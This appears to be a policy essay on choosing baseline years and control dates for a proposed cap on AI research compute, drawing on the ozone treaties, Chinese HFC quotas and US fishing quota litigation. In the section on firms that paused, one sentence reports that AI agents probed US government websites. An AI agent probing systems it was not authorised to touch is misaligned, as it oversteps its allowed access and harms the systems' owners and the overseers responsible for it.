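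In early 2023 some Chinese firms placed unusually large orders with Japanese suppliers before Tokyo had formally begun to consider controls, according to a source quoted by the South China Morning Post. The newspaper noted that there was still little hard data on stockpiling. If AI firms behave the same way, a rush could begin while a growth cap is still a rumour.

Stockpiling is an imperfect analogy for a rush to train, because chips left in boxes perform no computation. Buying chips would raise a firm's baseline immediately if the baseline counted chips owned, but only after the firm switched them on if it counted computing use.

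### Conditions for a rush in frontier training

There appears to be no public evidence that any AI developer has brought training forward because of the 2026 debate about pacing, and Anthropic has announced a delay in training its next model. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a firm that was rushing would have no reason to say so, and outsiders would struggle to tell its rush from ordinary growth.

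The other cases suggest that a rush depends on how the warning compares with the time it takes to act. A few months was enough for North Carolina landowners, who only had to dig ditches, but four years was too short for a power company to justify expanding an old plant. An AI firm can move chips from customers to research quickly, and even chips it has yet to order could arrive within the 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act.

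Spare capacity is harder to judge. Queensland's landholders had plenty of uncleared land, while most of the coal plants had almost no room to produce more. AI firms resemble the coal plants in that they keep few working chips idle, but they can divert some chips from their customers, whereas most coal plants had no other use for their fuel that they could cut back. The plants that bought on the spot market may be the best guide to AI firms, because they had some freedom to adjust and used it.

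People seem to rush to beat a limit even when they aren't certain it will affect them. Landowners in North Carolina felled trees without knowing that woodpeckers would arrive, and Chinese firms ordered Japanese machines when they only feared restrictions. Both could act on a guess because they lost little by acting early. Commercial growers of southern pine normally cut at 30 to 35 years, so an owner who felled old trees early gave up birds and good hunting but often earned more from timber. A Chinese chipmaker that bought a machine a year early could still use it.

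A firm loses very little by starting a training run a few weeks sooner to get it into the baseline year, so this can be worthwhile even if the firm thinks a cap has only a small chance of becoming law. To bring a run forward by a year, it has to use older chips and less efficient methods, and may have to turn away customers to free the capacity, so a rush on that scale would not be worthwhile while a US cap remains unlikely.

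AI firms are also already competing to train new models as early as they can, so they probably have less postponed work to bring forward than Queensland's landholders had. This would limit a rush before a ban, but it would do less to limit one before a growth cap, because a firm with no postponed work can still raise its baseline by running experiments it would otherwise have considered a waste of chips.

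## Choosing the baseline year: the ozone treaties

A firm can inflate its baseline with worthless experiments only before the baseline year ends. Regulators can prevent this by choosing a past year, but that year may be badly out of date. Leader uses 100 units of research compute this year, and on the trend Nardo reported, it would have used about 32 last year. With last year as the baseline, a 50% growth cap would allow Leader 47 units next year, less than half of what it uses now. A future year would match Leader's real size better, but Leader would have until the end of that year to inflate its baseline.

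Since 1987, governments have set baselines for three families of refrigerants, using past years, future years and averages. The analogy with AI is loose because the refrigerant limits fall over time and apply to whole countries, whose governments then decide what each producer may make.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed to limit them in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). The treaty limits each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

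The baseline for developed countries was 1986. Under the current wording of *Article 2A*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a developed country could consume no more CFCs than in 1986, starting in July 1989, six months after the treaty took force. It could produce up to 10% more than in 1986, but only to supply developing countries or to take over output from another country's plants. Governments signed the treaty eight months after 1986 ended, so nobody could raise their baseline in response to the signing. A far-sighted producer might still have increased output in time, because governments had already adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985.

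A past baseline year disadvantages anyone with a half-built factory, so the protocol made an exception. A developed country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 figure if the plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987 and national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987. These deadlines kept governments from raising their baselines by approving new plants after hearing about the treaty. The country also had to finish the plant by the end of 1990, and the extra output could not take its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

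An AI firm with a half-built data centre would have the same complaint about a past baseline, and regulators could address it with similar cutoff dates. Deciding how much to add to the firm's baseline would be harder because a data centre, unlike a CFC plant, has more than one use. It may be used to serve customers or for research, and the firm would have a strong incentive to say it had planned research.

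Developing countries got a future baseline. According to UNEP's *Article 5*, those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance for ten years. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. A past baseline would have held them to the output of very small industries. The ceiling limited gaming, because a country already at that level could not raise its baseline by consuming more.

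At least one country below the ceiling may have inflated its figures. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published a chart of one developing country's CFC consumption in its briefing *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007). The chart has a "bump" shortly before and during 1995–1997, which the group believed the approaching baseline had caused. This evidence is thin because the briefing does not name the country, the campaigners chose the example, and a booming economy could produce the same bump. The group also acknowledged that such a rise could be in actual production or only in reported production, which a chart of official figures can't distinguish.

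### Replacing a 2015 baseline in 2007

Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer. Developing countries' original baseline year for HCFCs was further in the future than any other in the ozone agreements. It was 2015, with a freeze by 2016, according to EFCTC, a trade body for fluorocarbon makers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* shows that production could then stay at the 2015 level until 2040.

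Under this rule, every tonne of growth before 2015 would have raised the limit for the next 25 years. UNEP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) forecast that consumption would rise by 78% between 2005 and 2015, and said this was at the lower end of the forecasts. The Environmental Investigation Agency assumed growth of 10.9% a year, which would almost triple consumption over the same period. Either rate of growth could have occurred without anyone gaming the baseline.

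In September 2007 the treaty's members replaced the 2015 baseline with the average of 2009 and 2010, and brought the freeze forward to 2013 (UNEP, *Decision XIX/6*). If consumption had grown steadily, the new baseline would be about 27% lower than the old one at the task force's growth rate, and 43% lower at the campaigners' rate. The EPA estimated that the decision would cut developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58%, but much of that comes from reductions the decision also added from 2015 onwards.

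The new baseline years were still in the near future. The Environmental Investigation Agency had argued for a 2007 baseline and a freeze in 2008, and calculated that waiting three years longer would mean another 1.1 million tonnes of HCFCs. Producers had spare capacity and could raise output in response to a future baseline. UNEP found that the plants then earning carbon credits, which made most of the developing world's HCFC-22, ran at about 70% of capacity. These plants also had a separate reason to produce more, because the credits paid them for destroying a by-product.

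One practical argument for waiting was that the data could improve. Even the campaigners complained that the reported figures were unreliable, and the 2007 decision directed the treaty's fund to help countries survey their HCFC use to improve their baseline data. A past year is safe from a rush, but if nobody measured it properly, its figures are open to dispute and false claims. With a future year, regulators can tell firms beforehand what to record. This matters for AI because there is no agreed standard for counting research compute, and firms may have kept incompatible records.

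### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, were the next replacement. They don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat, so governments added them to the treaty in October 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. UNEP's *Article 2J* sets the baseline for most developed countries at their average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of their HCFC baseline. Their first limit, in 2019, was 90% of that baseline.

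Developing countries had to choose future baseline years and disagreed about which. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) tabulates what each group wanted that July. India asked for 2028–2030, with a freeze in 2031. The Gulf states wanted 2024–2026, and China and Pakistan wanted years between 2019 and 2025. The European Union, the African countries and the Pacific islands were among those who proposed 2017–2019 for all developing countries. India had a good reason to want late years even if no Indian producer gamed the figures, because a country that expects its air-conditioning market to boom can expect a larger limit from a later baseline.

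The compromise split developing countries into two groups. China and most others use 2020–2022 as their baseline years, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states use 2024–2026. Both groups add 65% of their HCFC baseline.

The HCFC component accounts for the switch from HCFCs to HFCs, which was already under way. EPA's *Benefits of Addressing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016) gave this reason for a similar proposal by the United States, Canada and Mexico, noting that HFCs had already replaced HCFCs in many uses, particularly in developed countries. Without the HCFC component, a country that still relied on HCFCs would have received a small HFC limit just as its factories were about to switch. Developed countries' earlier baseline for HCFCs works the same way, adding 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption to 1989 HCFC consumption, according to UNEP.

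The HCFC component also weakens the incentive to rush. China's HCFC baseline came from 2009 and 2010, so no producer could change it in 2020. If a fixed component makes up half of a baseline, producing 20% more in the remaining baseline years raises the total by only 10%.

| Limit | Baseline | Over when agreed? | Limit starts | Gap after baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries | 1986 | Yes | July 1989 | 2.5 years |
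| CFCs, developing countries | 1995–1997, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | No | July 1999 | 1.5 years |
| HCFCs, developing countries, old rule | 2015 | No | January 2016 | None |
| HCFCs, developing countries, new rule | 2009–2010 | No | January 2013 | 2 years |
| HFCs, most developed countries | 2011–2013 plus 15% of HCFC baseline | Yes | January 2019 (a 10% cut) | 5 years |
| HFCs, China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 plus 65% of HCFC baseline | No | January 2024 | 1 year |
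| HFCs, India, Pakistan, Gulf states, Iran and Iraq | 2024–2026 plus 65% of HCFC baseline | No | January 2028 | 1 year |

In every row, developed countries accepted a past baseline and developing countries got a future one. Frontier AI firms are rich, but their rapid growth puts them closer to India's position in 2016 than to Europe's.

### Chinese producers in the baseline years

China makes more than 70% of the world's HFCs, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Its producers knew the baseline years more than three years before those years began, which was long enough to build a plant. But China did not formally accept the amendment until June 2021, halfway through the baseline period, so a producer that expanded in 2020 did not yet know whether the limit would apply to it.

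The treaty gives China a national baseline, which the government divides among producers. The environment ministry's draft plan for the first year, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, applies the treaty's formula to 18 HFCs. The quotas cover producers and importers, but not yet users or exporters. The final national baseline was 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for production and 905 million for domestic use. For 2024 the ministry issued a separate quota for each chemical and held back the HCFC component of the baseline, so producers shared only the part that extra output in 2020–2022 could have raised. Four companies received 73% of the production quota.

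One extra tonne in any of the three baseline years raises China's average by a third of a tonne. The treaty lets China use 100% of its baseline through 2028, 90% through 2034, 70% through 2039 and 50% through 2044. Over those 21 years, the extra tonne gives its producer about 5.5 tonnes of allowance, assuming the government passes on the whole gain. Under a 50% annual growth cap with a three-year average baseline, one extra unit would give an AI firm 6.6 units of allowance in only five years.

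Chinese producers had also seen refrigerant prices rise significantly when HCFC quotas made supply short, according to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (August 2020), a trade journal report. It reported that some producers were therefore speeding up the construction of HFC plants, to have them ready for the baseline period and compete for quota. *制冷剂* (Tang, Zhang and Xing, 2024), a brokerage note, also attributes the large expansion of capacity between 2018 and 2022 to the competition for quota.

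Producers then had to sell what the new plants made. The Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that from 2020 to 2022 they chased sales volume almost regardless of cost. The price of R32, an HFC used in air conditioners, fell steeply, and the newspaper described the industry as losing money on every tonne throughout the period. An official at Juhua, which ended up with the largest quota, called those three years the least profitable in the industry's history.

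The accounts agree with one another, but demand for HFCs was also rising at the time. China's consumption was already growing by about 20% a year, according to Peking University (2019). At that rate it would rise by 73% in three years, so a firm that only wanted to keep up with demand would have built plants too. China also had to cut its HCFCs by 35% by 2020, which pushed makers of air conditioners towards R32. New demand could explain the new plants, but it is a poor explanation for three years of losses, since strong demand would normally keep prices up.

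Weak demand could explain the losses. CCR reported falling sales of refrigerants for cars, and the pandemic disrupted car making and much else in 2020. Prices had also begun to fall before the baseline period. According to Wang and Wang (2023), in *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近*, HFC prices fell sharply from 2019 and recovered briefly in late 2021, when raw materials became more expensive. JARN's *Refrigerant Industry Faces Damage Due to Price Drops* (2020) reports that even R22 became steadily cheaper in the first half of 2019. R22 is an HCFC whose baseline years had ended in 2010, so nobody could win quota by selling it cheaply, and something else was evidently pushing refrigerant prices down.

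Ordinary overbuilding is a third possibility. Once a chemical plant exists, its owner will usually keep it running as long as the price covers materials and energy, even if the business loses money once the cost of the plant is counted. Sales below running costs would be much stronger evidence of a race for quota, but "losing money on every tonne" could describe either kind of loss. The sources also have interests. Juhua's management would rather blame a race that was over than a lasting glut, and Wang and Wang were recommending Juhua's shares.

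A race for quota probably added to capacity and output. The best evidence is the report from August 2020, because it described the motive at the time, before anyone had three years of losses to excuse. The size of the effect is unknown. Estimating it would require an estimate of how much Chinese firms would have produced without the baseline, which depends heavily on whether demand would have kept growing at 20%. Producers in developed countries, whose baseline years had ended in 2013, might be a useful comparison group.

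The government did not freeze capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs until 28 December 2021, and CGTN (2022) reported that the ban on new or larger plants applied from 1 January. Only one baseline year remained by then, and producers could still increase output at their existing plants.

The resulting limit is loose. China consumed HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, according to Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising*. Its consumption baseline is nearly 18% higher. Some of that gap is deliberate, because the baseline includes an HCFC component to leave room for HFCs to replace HCFCs, so the gap doesn't measure how much producers gamed the baseline.

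Even a recent baseline needs adjusting after a while. By 2026 China had raised its quota for HFC-245fa because heat pumps were using much more of it, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry body.

The EPA divided US HFC allowances among companies active in 2020, based on each company's three highest years, not necessarily consecutive, between 2011 and 2019. That period had ended before the enabling law passed in 2020. Using the highest years keeps a bad year from reducing a company's allowance. This would do little for AI firms, because when a firm triples in size every year, its three highest years are nearly always the last three.

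### Nardo's anchor date

Nardo's schedule counts growth from 1 January 2022, about fifteen months before *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* appeared. Nardo calls this a "schelling date", a date people might settle on without bargaining. Counting from the day of the negotiation, the natural alternative, would reward delay.

The proposed baseline years drifted during the HFC talks. An early draft amendment circulated by UNEP used 2004–2006, in brackets because the years were still open. A later proposal from Micronesia, also circulated by UNEP, suggested 2014–2016 for developed countries, and the final text uses 2011–2013. This could have happened without anyone stalling on purpose. Early years look out of date as negotiations go on, and if use is growing, a later baseline sets a higher limit.

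Holding the anchor still has a price, which rises with time. Consider a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eighteen times the estimate for GPT-4. If runs had kept growing from GPT-4 at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, one of this size would have arrived in autumn 2025. Nardo's schedule starts from 10^24 in 2022, so the limit reaches 5 × 10^26 when

2022 + (26.7 − 24) / 0.2 = 2035.5

The run would exceed the 2035 limit of 3.98 × 10^26 but be lawful under the 2036 limit of 6.31 × 10^26. In 2026 it would be 79 times the limit.

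A general formula gives the length of the standstill. Suppose the anchor is m years old when the cap begins, and use has been multiplying by G each year while the cap would have allowed 1 + g. The firm must wait

m × (ln G / ln(1 + g) − 1)

years before its limit catches up with what it already does. On Nardo's figures the bracket is 0.5/0.2 − 1, or 1.5, so each year of backdating adds a year and a half of standstill. For Leader under a 50% cap it is about 1.8 years. A growth cap with an old anchor therefore starts as a pause, with the overhang that the cap was supposed to avoid. Nardo did not regard the standstill as a defect, arguing that the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a technology like ChatGPT anyway.

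One reader objected that the ceiling has to start "where we already are". Adoption seemed far less likely under Nardo's date, because every developer without a model like GPT-4 would have to agree to be second-class until 2029 while OpenAI kept the one it had. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked although the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons, and repeated that a current date would reward delay. Another commenter was unconvinced, because the nuclear powers could threaten embargo or invasion against countries that refused, and OpenAI can't do that to Meta. Several of the countries that stayed outside the nuclear treaty also built weapons.

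Nardo also defended the proposal by saying it is only a target, so no firm has to sign it. That answers the objection if the proposal is just a slogan, but not once somebody tries to turn the target into a rule.

The ozone treaties support the objection up to a point. Developed countries accepted past baselines, including the previous year in 1987, but countries that expected rapid growth held out for future ones and got them. Unlike a treaty, though, a national law doesn't need the consent of those it binds. Leader could lobby against a past baseline, and might well succeed, but it couldn't opt out of the law.

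### Past, averaged and future baselines for Leader

Suppose a legislature announces a 50% cap at the start of this year. Leader used 10 units the year before last and 32 last year. It plans to use 100 this year and, without a cap, 316 next year. The table shows its allowance in year 2 (the year after next), first if Leader behaves normally and then if it uses 20% more in the last baseline year, provided that year hasn't already ended.

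| Baseline | Baseline figure | Year 2 allowance | Year 2 allowance after a 20% rush | Head start from the rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 32 | 71 | 71 | None |
| Average of the last two years and this year | 47 | 106 | 121 | 4 months |
| This year | 100 | 225 | 270 | 5 months |
| Next year | 316 | 474 | 569 | 5 months |

The cap starts next year in the first three rows. In the last row it starts in year 2, so Leader also has an extra year with no limit.

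The choice of year matters much more than the rush. Moving the baseline from this year to next year more than doubles Leader's allowance even without gaming, while a 20% rush raises it by a fifth. For AI, the worst feature of a future baseline is probably the ordinary growth it includes. If a legislature waited more than three years to start the baseline period, as the Kigali Amendment did for China, research compute could grow more than thirtyfold on Nardo's trend in the meantime. The advantage of an early year shrinks if growth slows, and disappears if firms would have grown by 50% a year anyway.

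Averaging over three years dilutes a rush less when a company is growing fast. Leader's 20 extra units add only 6.7 to its three-year average, but that still raises the baseline by 14%, because Leader was small in the first two years and the latest year makes up 71% of the three-year total. China's HFC producers had three baseline years of broadly similar size, so averaging diluted a rush in any one of them much more.

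A geometric mean would suit rapid growth better. Regulators would multiply the three figures and take the cube root, which gives Leader a baseline of 32. A 20% rush in the final year would then raise that baseline by only 6%, a head start of less than two months. However, any firm that used no compute in one of the three years, such as a young firm, would have a baseline of zero.

Using last year's figure as the baseline removes the incentive to rush, but Leader would have to cut its research from 100 units to 47 next year and would not regain its present size until year 3. Regulators could make the cut smaller by counting the permitted growth from the baseline year, as Nardo's formula does. Leader would then be allowed 71 units next year and 107 in year 2.

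They could also meet the demand to start from where firms are now by multiplying every firm's figure for last year by the same factor, instead of using this year's records. With a factor of about 3.2, Leader would start from 100, and if the legislature fixed the factor in advance, nothing Leader did this year would change that. In the US allocation of HFCs, past activity similarly determines each company's share, while the law determines the total. A firm that had grown by more than the factor would lose out, and one that had shrunk would get allowance it didn't need.

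For a US cap, 2025 is probably the last year whose figures firms are unlikely to have inflated, since the debate about pacing had not yet become serious. If a law passed in 2027, a firm that had followed Nardo's trend would by then be using ten times its 2025 figure. The factor would have to make up nearly all of that difference, so firms would have little reason to run useless experiments and a strong reason to lobby over the factor.

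## Deciding whose past activity counts: fishing quotas and control dates

Even if a law fixes a common growth factor in advance, each firm's share still depends on its own records. American fishery regulators have divided fishing quotas by past catch since the 1990s, and boat owners have sued them over which years and which people should count. Like AI firms, boat owners could see the rules coming and had time to build up a record. The analogy is loose, though, because nature limits a fishery's catch, while an AI firm's compute can triple in a year.

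### Fishing at a loss to earn quota

Nobody owns a wild fish until someone catches it. If regulators close the season once the fleet has caught a set total, every boat owner has a reason to buy a faster boat and get to the fish first. An *individual fishing quota* ends this race by giving each holder a percentage of the total. A holder with 2% of a 1,000-tonne total can catch 20 tonnes at any time in the season.

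Most quota programmes divide the fish by catch history, the record of what each person or boat landed in certain qualifying years. Giving out rights based on past activity is called *grandfathering*. The rights are valuable and usually free. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999), a study for Congress, reported no known case in which the first recipients had paid for their quota.

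This can make it worth fishing at a loss. Suppose an owner expects this year to be the only qualifying year, so that each extra tonne landed now brings a permanent right to land about one tonne a year. If that right earns $200 a year and the owner discounts future money at 10%, it is worth $2,000 today. With a 20% chance that the programme goes ahead on those terms, the owner can lose up to $400 on each extra tonne and still break even on average.

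The owner's gain comes out of other owners' shares. If ten boats normally land 100 tonnes each and one lands 120 in the qualifying year, that boat gets 11.8% of the quota instead of 10%. If all ten land 120, each still gets 10%, and they have all lost money without gaining any quota. A growth cap with a separate baseline for each firm is worse, because if Leader, Second and Entrant all rush by 20%, each gets an allowance 20% larger, and so does the industry.

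The evidence that owners do this is mostly anecdotal. The National Research Council reported "considerable evidence" that people entered fisheries and fished harder before quotas began, and heard testimony that this was a widespread problem in the halibut, sablefish, surf clam and ocean quahog programmes. It did not estimate how many boats or tonnes were involved. Some of this testimony may have come from established fishermen, who had an interest in portraying newcomers as speculators.

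According to the same testimony, discussion at a meeting or the start of certain kinds of data collection could be enough to set off the speculation. The council therefore recommended collecting data routinely, separately from any particular proposal. It is too late to keep the idea of an AI cap quiet, but routine reporting of compute would at least stop requests for figures from signalling a coming limit.

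### Who received quota in Alaska

In Alaska's halibut and sablefish programme, the details of the formula determined who received a share and how large it was. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (Kleinfeld 1996), a person qualified only if they had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. The size of the share then depended on the person's highest total landings between 1984 and 1990. Each year, regulators multiplied the share by the allowable catch to get the number of pounds the person could land.

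Like the US formula for HFCs, Alaska's ignores an owner's bad years, but it also favours owners whose catches vary a lot. Suppose three boats each average 15 tonnes a year. Two alternate between 10 and 20 tonnes, in opposite years, while the third lands 15 every year. The fleet catches 45 tonnes every year, but the boats' best years add up to 55. If regulators divide 45 tonnes in proportion to those best years, the two erratic boats get 16.4 tonnes each and the steady one gets 12.3.

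The National Research Council also criticised the rules in Alaska for recognising past participation so liberally that many people received shares too small to fish profitably.

Others received nothing, including one plaintiff who had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but fished for salmon elsewhere during the three qualifying years. Anyone who started in 1991 had to buy quota from someone who had fished earlier. Crew members who had fished throughout got no quota unless they had owned or leased a boat, while some owners who qualified had probably never fished and had bought boats for the tax breaks.

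The regulators left out the crews because owners had put up the capital, excess investment in boats was the problem to be solved, and each crew member's share of the catch was hard to document. That difficulty doesn't fully explain the decision. The National Research Council points out that Iceland also gave the quota to boat owners, even though it has full records of crew participation.

AI regulators would face a similar question about rented chips, which a cloud company owns but a developer uses. If both could claim the same computation, regulators would count it twice. Alaska's rule gave credit to people who leased boats. Crediting the developer would likewise make sense for a cap on research, because the developer decides what to train and how much research to do.

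Regulators would also have to decide what happens to a company's activity record when the company is sold. In the Pacific whiting fishery, off Washington, Oregon and California, the catch history was attached to the fishing permit, so whoever held the permit when the programme began received the quota. Eighteen permits changed hands after 2003. If an AI baseline worked the same way, Leader could raise its allowance by buying a struggling lab, even if it had no use for the lab's staff or models.

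### Control dates

Regulators need time to write a quota programme, and owners can fish speculatively while they wait for it. To discourage this, regulators announce a *control date*, after which new activity may not count towards a future allocation.

The whiting fishery got a control date when regulators began to consider quotas for trawlers. In January 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency responsible, announced a date of 6 November 2003. That date had passed two months earlier, so nobody could respond to the announcement by adding to their record before it. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024), a later notice, published in April 2018, used a date of 15 September 2017.

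Under that later notice, the council "may or may not provide credit" for what fishermen did after the date, which is standard. A control date doesn't commit regulators to anything, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Dates for Greater Atlantic Region Fisheries* (2015). They may later choose another date or set up a programme that doesn't use one.

Regulators can therefore announce a control date easily, but firms may doubt that they will keep to it. Suppose a cap has a 20% chance of happening and would take its baseline from this year. At the lower value of permission used earlier, Leader could expect to gain $48 million from one extra unit of research compute. If regulators announced a control date just before the year began, and Leader thought there was a 75% chance that they would keep to it, the expected gain would fall to $12 million.

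But Leader also learns from the announcement that regulators are serious. If the perceived chance of a cap doubles to 40%, the expected gain is $24 million. That is still half the gain before the announcement, but only because Leader mostly trusts the date. If Leader thought regulators were more likely than not to abandon the date, the announcement would make the rush worse.

The fisheries service made much the same argument when fishermen asked it to count later years. *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (Ikuta, 2016) records the agency's warning that if regulators kept announcing control dates and abandoning them, fishermen would treat each new date as a signal to fish harder. The agency also thought it unfair to reward people who had speculated and disadvantage those who had heeded the control date.

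### Lawsuits over old qualifying years

US fisheries law makes it hard to keep to a control date because it requires regulators to consider "present participation in the fishery", and the control date may be years old by the time a programme is ready.

In the Alaska case, the last qualifying year was 1990, but the final rule came out in November 1993. The plaintiffs argued that the rule could not reasonably count someone who last fished in 1988 as a present participant while excluding someone who fished in 1991, 1992 and 1993. The government caused part of the delay by taking 379 days to complete a step that by law should have taken 110.

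Kleinfeld and the other judges still upheld the rule. They noted that the qualifying years had been roughly "present" when the regulators began work in 1990, and that counting later years would have encouraged the speculative investment and overfishing that the programme was supposed to stop. But they thought the three-year gap "pushed the limits of reasonableness", and called the case troubling because innocent people had lost their livelihoods.

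The gap in the whiting fishery was longer. The programme took over five years to design, and the final rules came out in 2010. Boats received quota based on their catch from 1994 to 2003, and onshore processors received quota based on the fish they handled from 1998 to 2004. Pacific Dawn, a fishing company that had caught much more whiting in the years just before 2010, sued along with several others.

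They won the first round in 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pacific Dawn, LLC v. Pritzker* (2013), the agency lost because it had not properly explained why it relied on the control date for some purposes but not others. It had stopped at 2003 for boats, but had gone on to 2004 for processors and had looked at catches up to 2006 for overfished species. The judge told the agency to reconsider, and it compared its original years with three alternatives for the boats that delivered to shore:

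| Qualifying years | Quota that would change hands | Permits gaining | Permits losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2007 | 6.3% | 27 | 38 |
| 1994–2010 | 9.0% | 25 | 40 |
| 2000–2010 | 17.4% | 28 | 37 |

The agency kept the original years. It cited the credibility of the control date and argued that counting recent years would concentrate quota in fewer hands and move it northwards, away from older fishing towns. It also gave a better explanation for its treatment of the processors. The first notice had not made clear that it covered them, and before the notice some had invested in plants that only started handling fish in 2003 and 2004.

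The companies sued again, this time over inactive permits. Under the original years, 10.2% of the shore-based quota went to 20 permits that had landed no whiting in that part of the fishery after 2003. The agency replied that many of their owners had fished with other permits, for other species, or off Alaska, and that permits whose owners had not fished at all held only 1.3%. This does not fully answer the complaint, because an owner who fishes for crab may well be active but is not a present participant in the whiting fishery in any ordinary sense.

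The district court sided with the agency in 2013, and the appeals court agreed in 2016. Ikuta doubted that fishing in 2003 or 2004 could count as "present participation" in 2010, but held that the agency had considered present participation and had given good enough reasons for putting less weight on it. Courthouse News reported that Pacific Dawn still maintained that inactive companies were receiving a "windfall".

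These rulings show that regulators may legally keep using an old control date, but they don't establish whether doing so is wise, because under US law judges ask only whether the agency considered the right factors and gave a rational explanation.

They also don't show that the warning worked, since nobody knows how many boats stayed away. Six permits with no qualifying whiting catch in the original qualifying years would have earned quota if later years had counted, so some boats evidently took up whiting after 2003 despite the notice. Their owners may have hoped the date would be moved later, or just found whiting profitable.

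### A control date for compute

Regulators could announce that research compute used after a certain date might not count towards any future baseline. They should define research compute and name everyone the notice covers, including developers that rent their chips. The agency managing the whiting fishery had to give processors an extra year partly because its first notice was unclear.

A US agency would struggle to make the control date credible, since it can't impose a growth cap until Congress gives it the power. Firms would have to guess whether a future law would use the date, unless Congress wrote it into the law.

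The control date would also become outdated much faster than it did for whiting. On Nardo's trend, research compute would grow more than three-thousandfold in seven years, the length of the gap in the whiting case. Firms grow at different rates, so a common growth factor could not correct for this. If Entrant grew tenfold in a year while Leader and Second followed the trend, Entrant's share of the three firms' compute would rise from 5.9% to 16.5%. That is a shift of more than 10 percentage points in one year, whereas adding seven recent years to the whiting formula would have moved only 9% of the quota.

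Quota can be bought and sold, which softened the effect of the old dates on active fishermen. The holders of most shore-based permits still in use in 2011 landed substantially more whiting than their original quota allowed. An AI firm might find it harder to buy allowance, because the main sellers would be its rivals.

More money would also be at stake. The last alternative in the table would have moved about $3.7 million of quota, while Leader's extra 20 units were worth an expected $950 million. Leader could therefore afford to spend far more on lawyers than Pacific Dawn.

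### Hardship rules

Regulators could protect a firm that had a bad year by dropping each firm's lowest year from the average. Like the best-years rule for HFCs, though, this would do little to protect AI firms. Leader's lowest year is its first, so dropping it raises the three-year average from 47 units to 66, even though nothing went wrong that year. A rush of 20 units in the last year would then raise the baseline by 15%, compared with 14% without the rule.

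New firms have no history to average, so they need a different kind of help. Regulators could hold back a reserve for them. Cutting all three firms' year 1 allowances by 5% would free up 12.75 units, nearly as much as the 15 that Entrant would otherwise receive. Leader would give up 7.5 of its 150 units.

If twenty newcomers divided the reserve equally, each would get less than one unit, which is probably too little to compete at the frontier. The National Research Council suggested a lottery for a similar problem in Alaska, so that a few winners would get shares large enough to fish. For compute, regulators might prefer to choose on merit, such as a firm's safety record. Either way, they would have to check who controls each applicant, because otherwise Leader could set up a new company and claim from the reserve.

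The whiting processors' claim resembles that of an AI firm with a half-built data centre. Any exception for such firms should cover only commitments backed by evidence dated before the control date.

### Firms that paused

Baselines based on past use also penalise firms that held back. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the delay could be extended and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents probed US government websites.

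If 2026 became the baseline year, both pauses could lower the firms' allowances for as long as the cap lasted. If compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the last six weeks account for about 18% of the year's total, so a firm that stopped all research for those weeks would lose about 18% of its baseline. If it stopped only a training run that used a tenth of its research compute, it would lose about 2%, or nothing if it used the chips for other experiments.

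In the more drastic case, Second plans to use 60 units in the baseline year, with its use growing by about 10% a month, but stops all research in November and December. Those two months would have accounted for 15.3 units. The regulators could count only the compute that Second actually used, or scale up the other ten months to a full year. They could also credit Second with compute it didn't use, either at October's rate or according to its own plan.

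| Treatment of the pause | Baseline | Year 1 allowance | Time lost under a 50% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 60.0 | 90.0 | None |
| Ignore it | 44.7 | 67.0 | 8.7 months |
| Exclude both months | 53.6 | 80.4 | 3.3 months |
| Credit October's rate | 57.9 | 86.9 | 1 month |
| Credit Second's plan | 60.0 | 90.0 | None |

If regulators ignore Second's precautionary two-month pause, its allowance falls almost nine months behind, on top of the delay to its research. That is a serious deterrent to pausing, even before anyone knows whether there will be a cap. At the $48 million a unit calculated for Leader, the missing 15.3 units would cost Second about $730 million in expected future allowance.

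Excluding the paused months is simple, but the result depends on when the firm paused. Second paused during the busiest months of the year, so its baseline is still lower than if it hadn't paused. If it had paused in January and February instead, scaling up the other ten months would have given it a baseline of 65, and it would have gained from pausing. Regulators could let every firm drop its two lowest months, which avoids deciding what counts as a pause. But a firm identical to Second that never paused would then get a baseline of 65, and Second's would still be about 17% lower.

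Crediting Second with what it had planned to do removes the penalty completely, but a firm can easily exaggerate its plans. Using October's rate, which comes from the firm's records, makes up for most of the loss. But Second could rush in October, knowing that the figure would count three times, so an average of several earlier months would be safer. Regulators should also require the firm to announce the pause when it begins. Otherwise a firm whose chips were broken, or that needed them all for customers in December, could later claim that it had paused its research out of caution.

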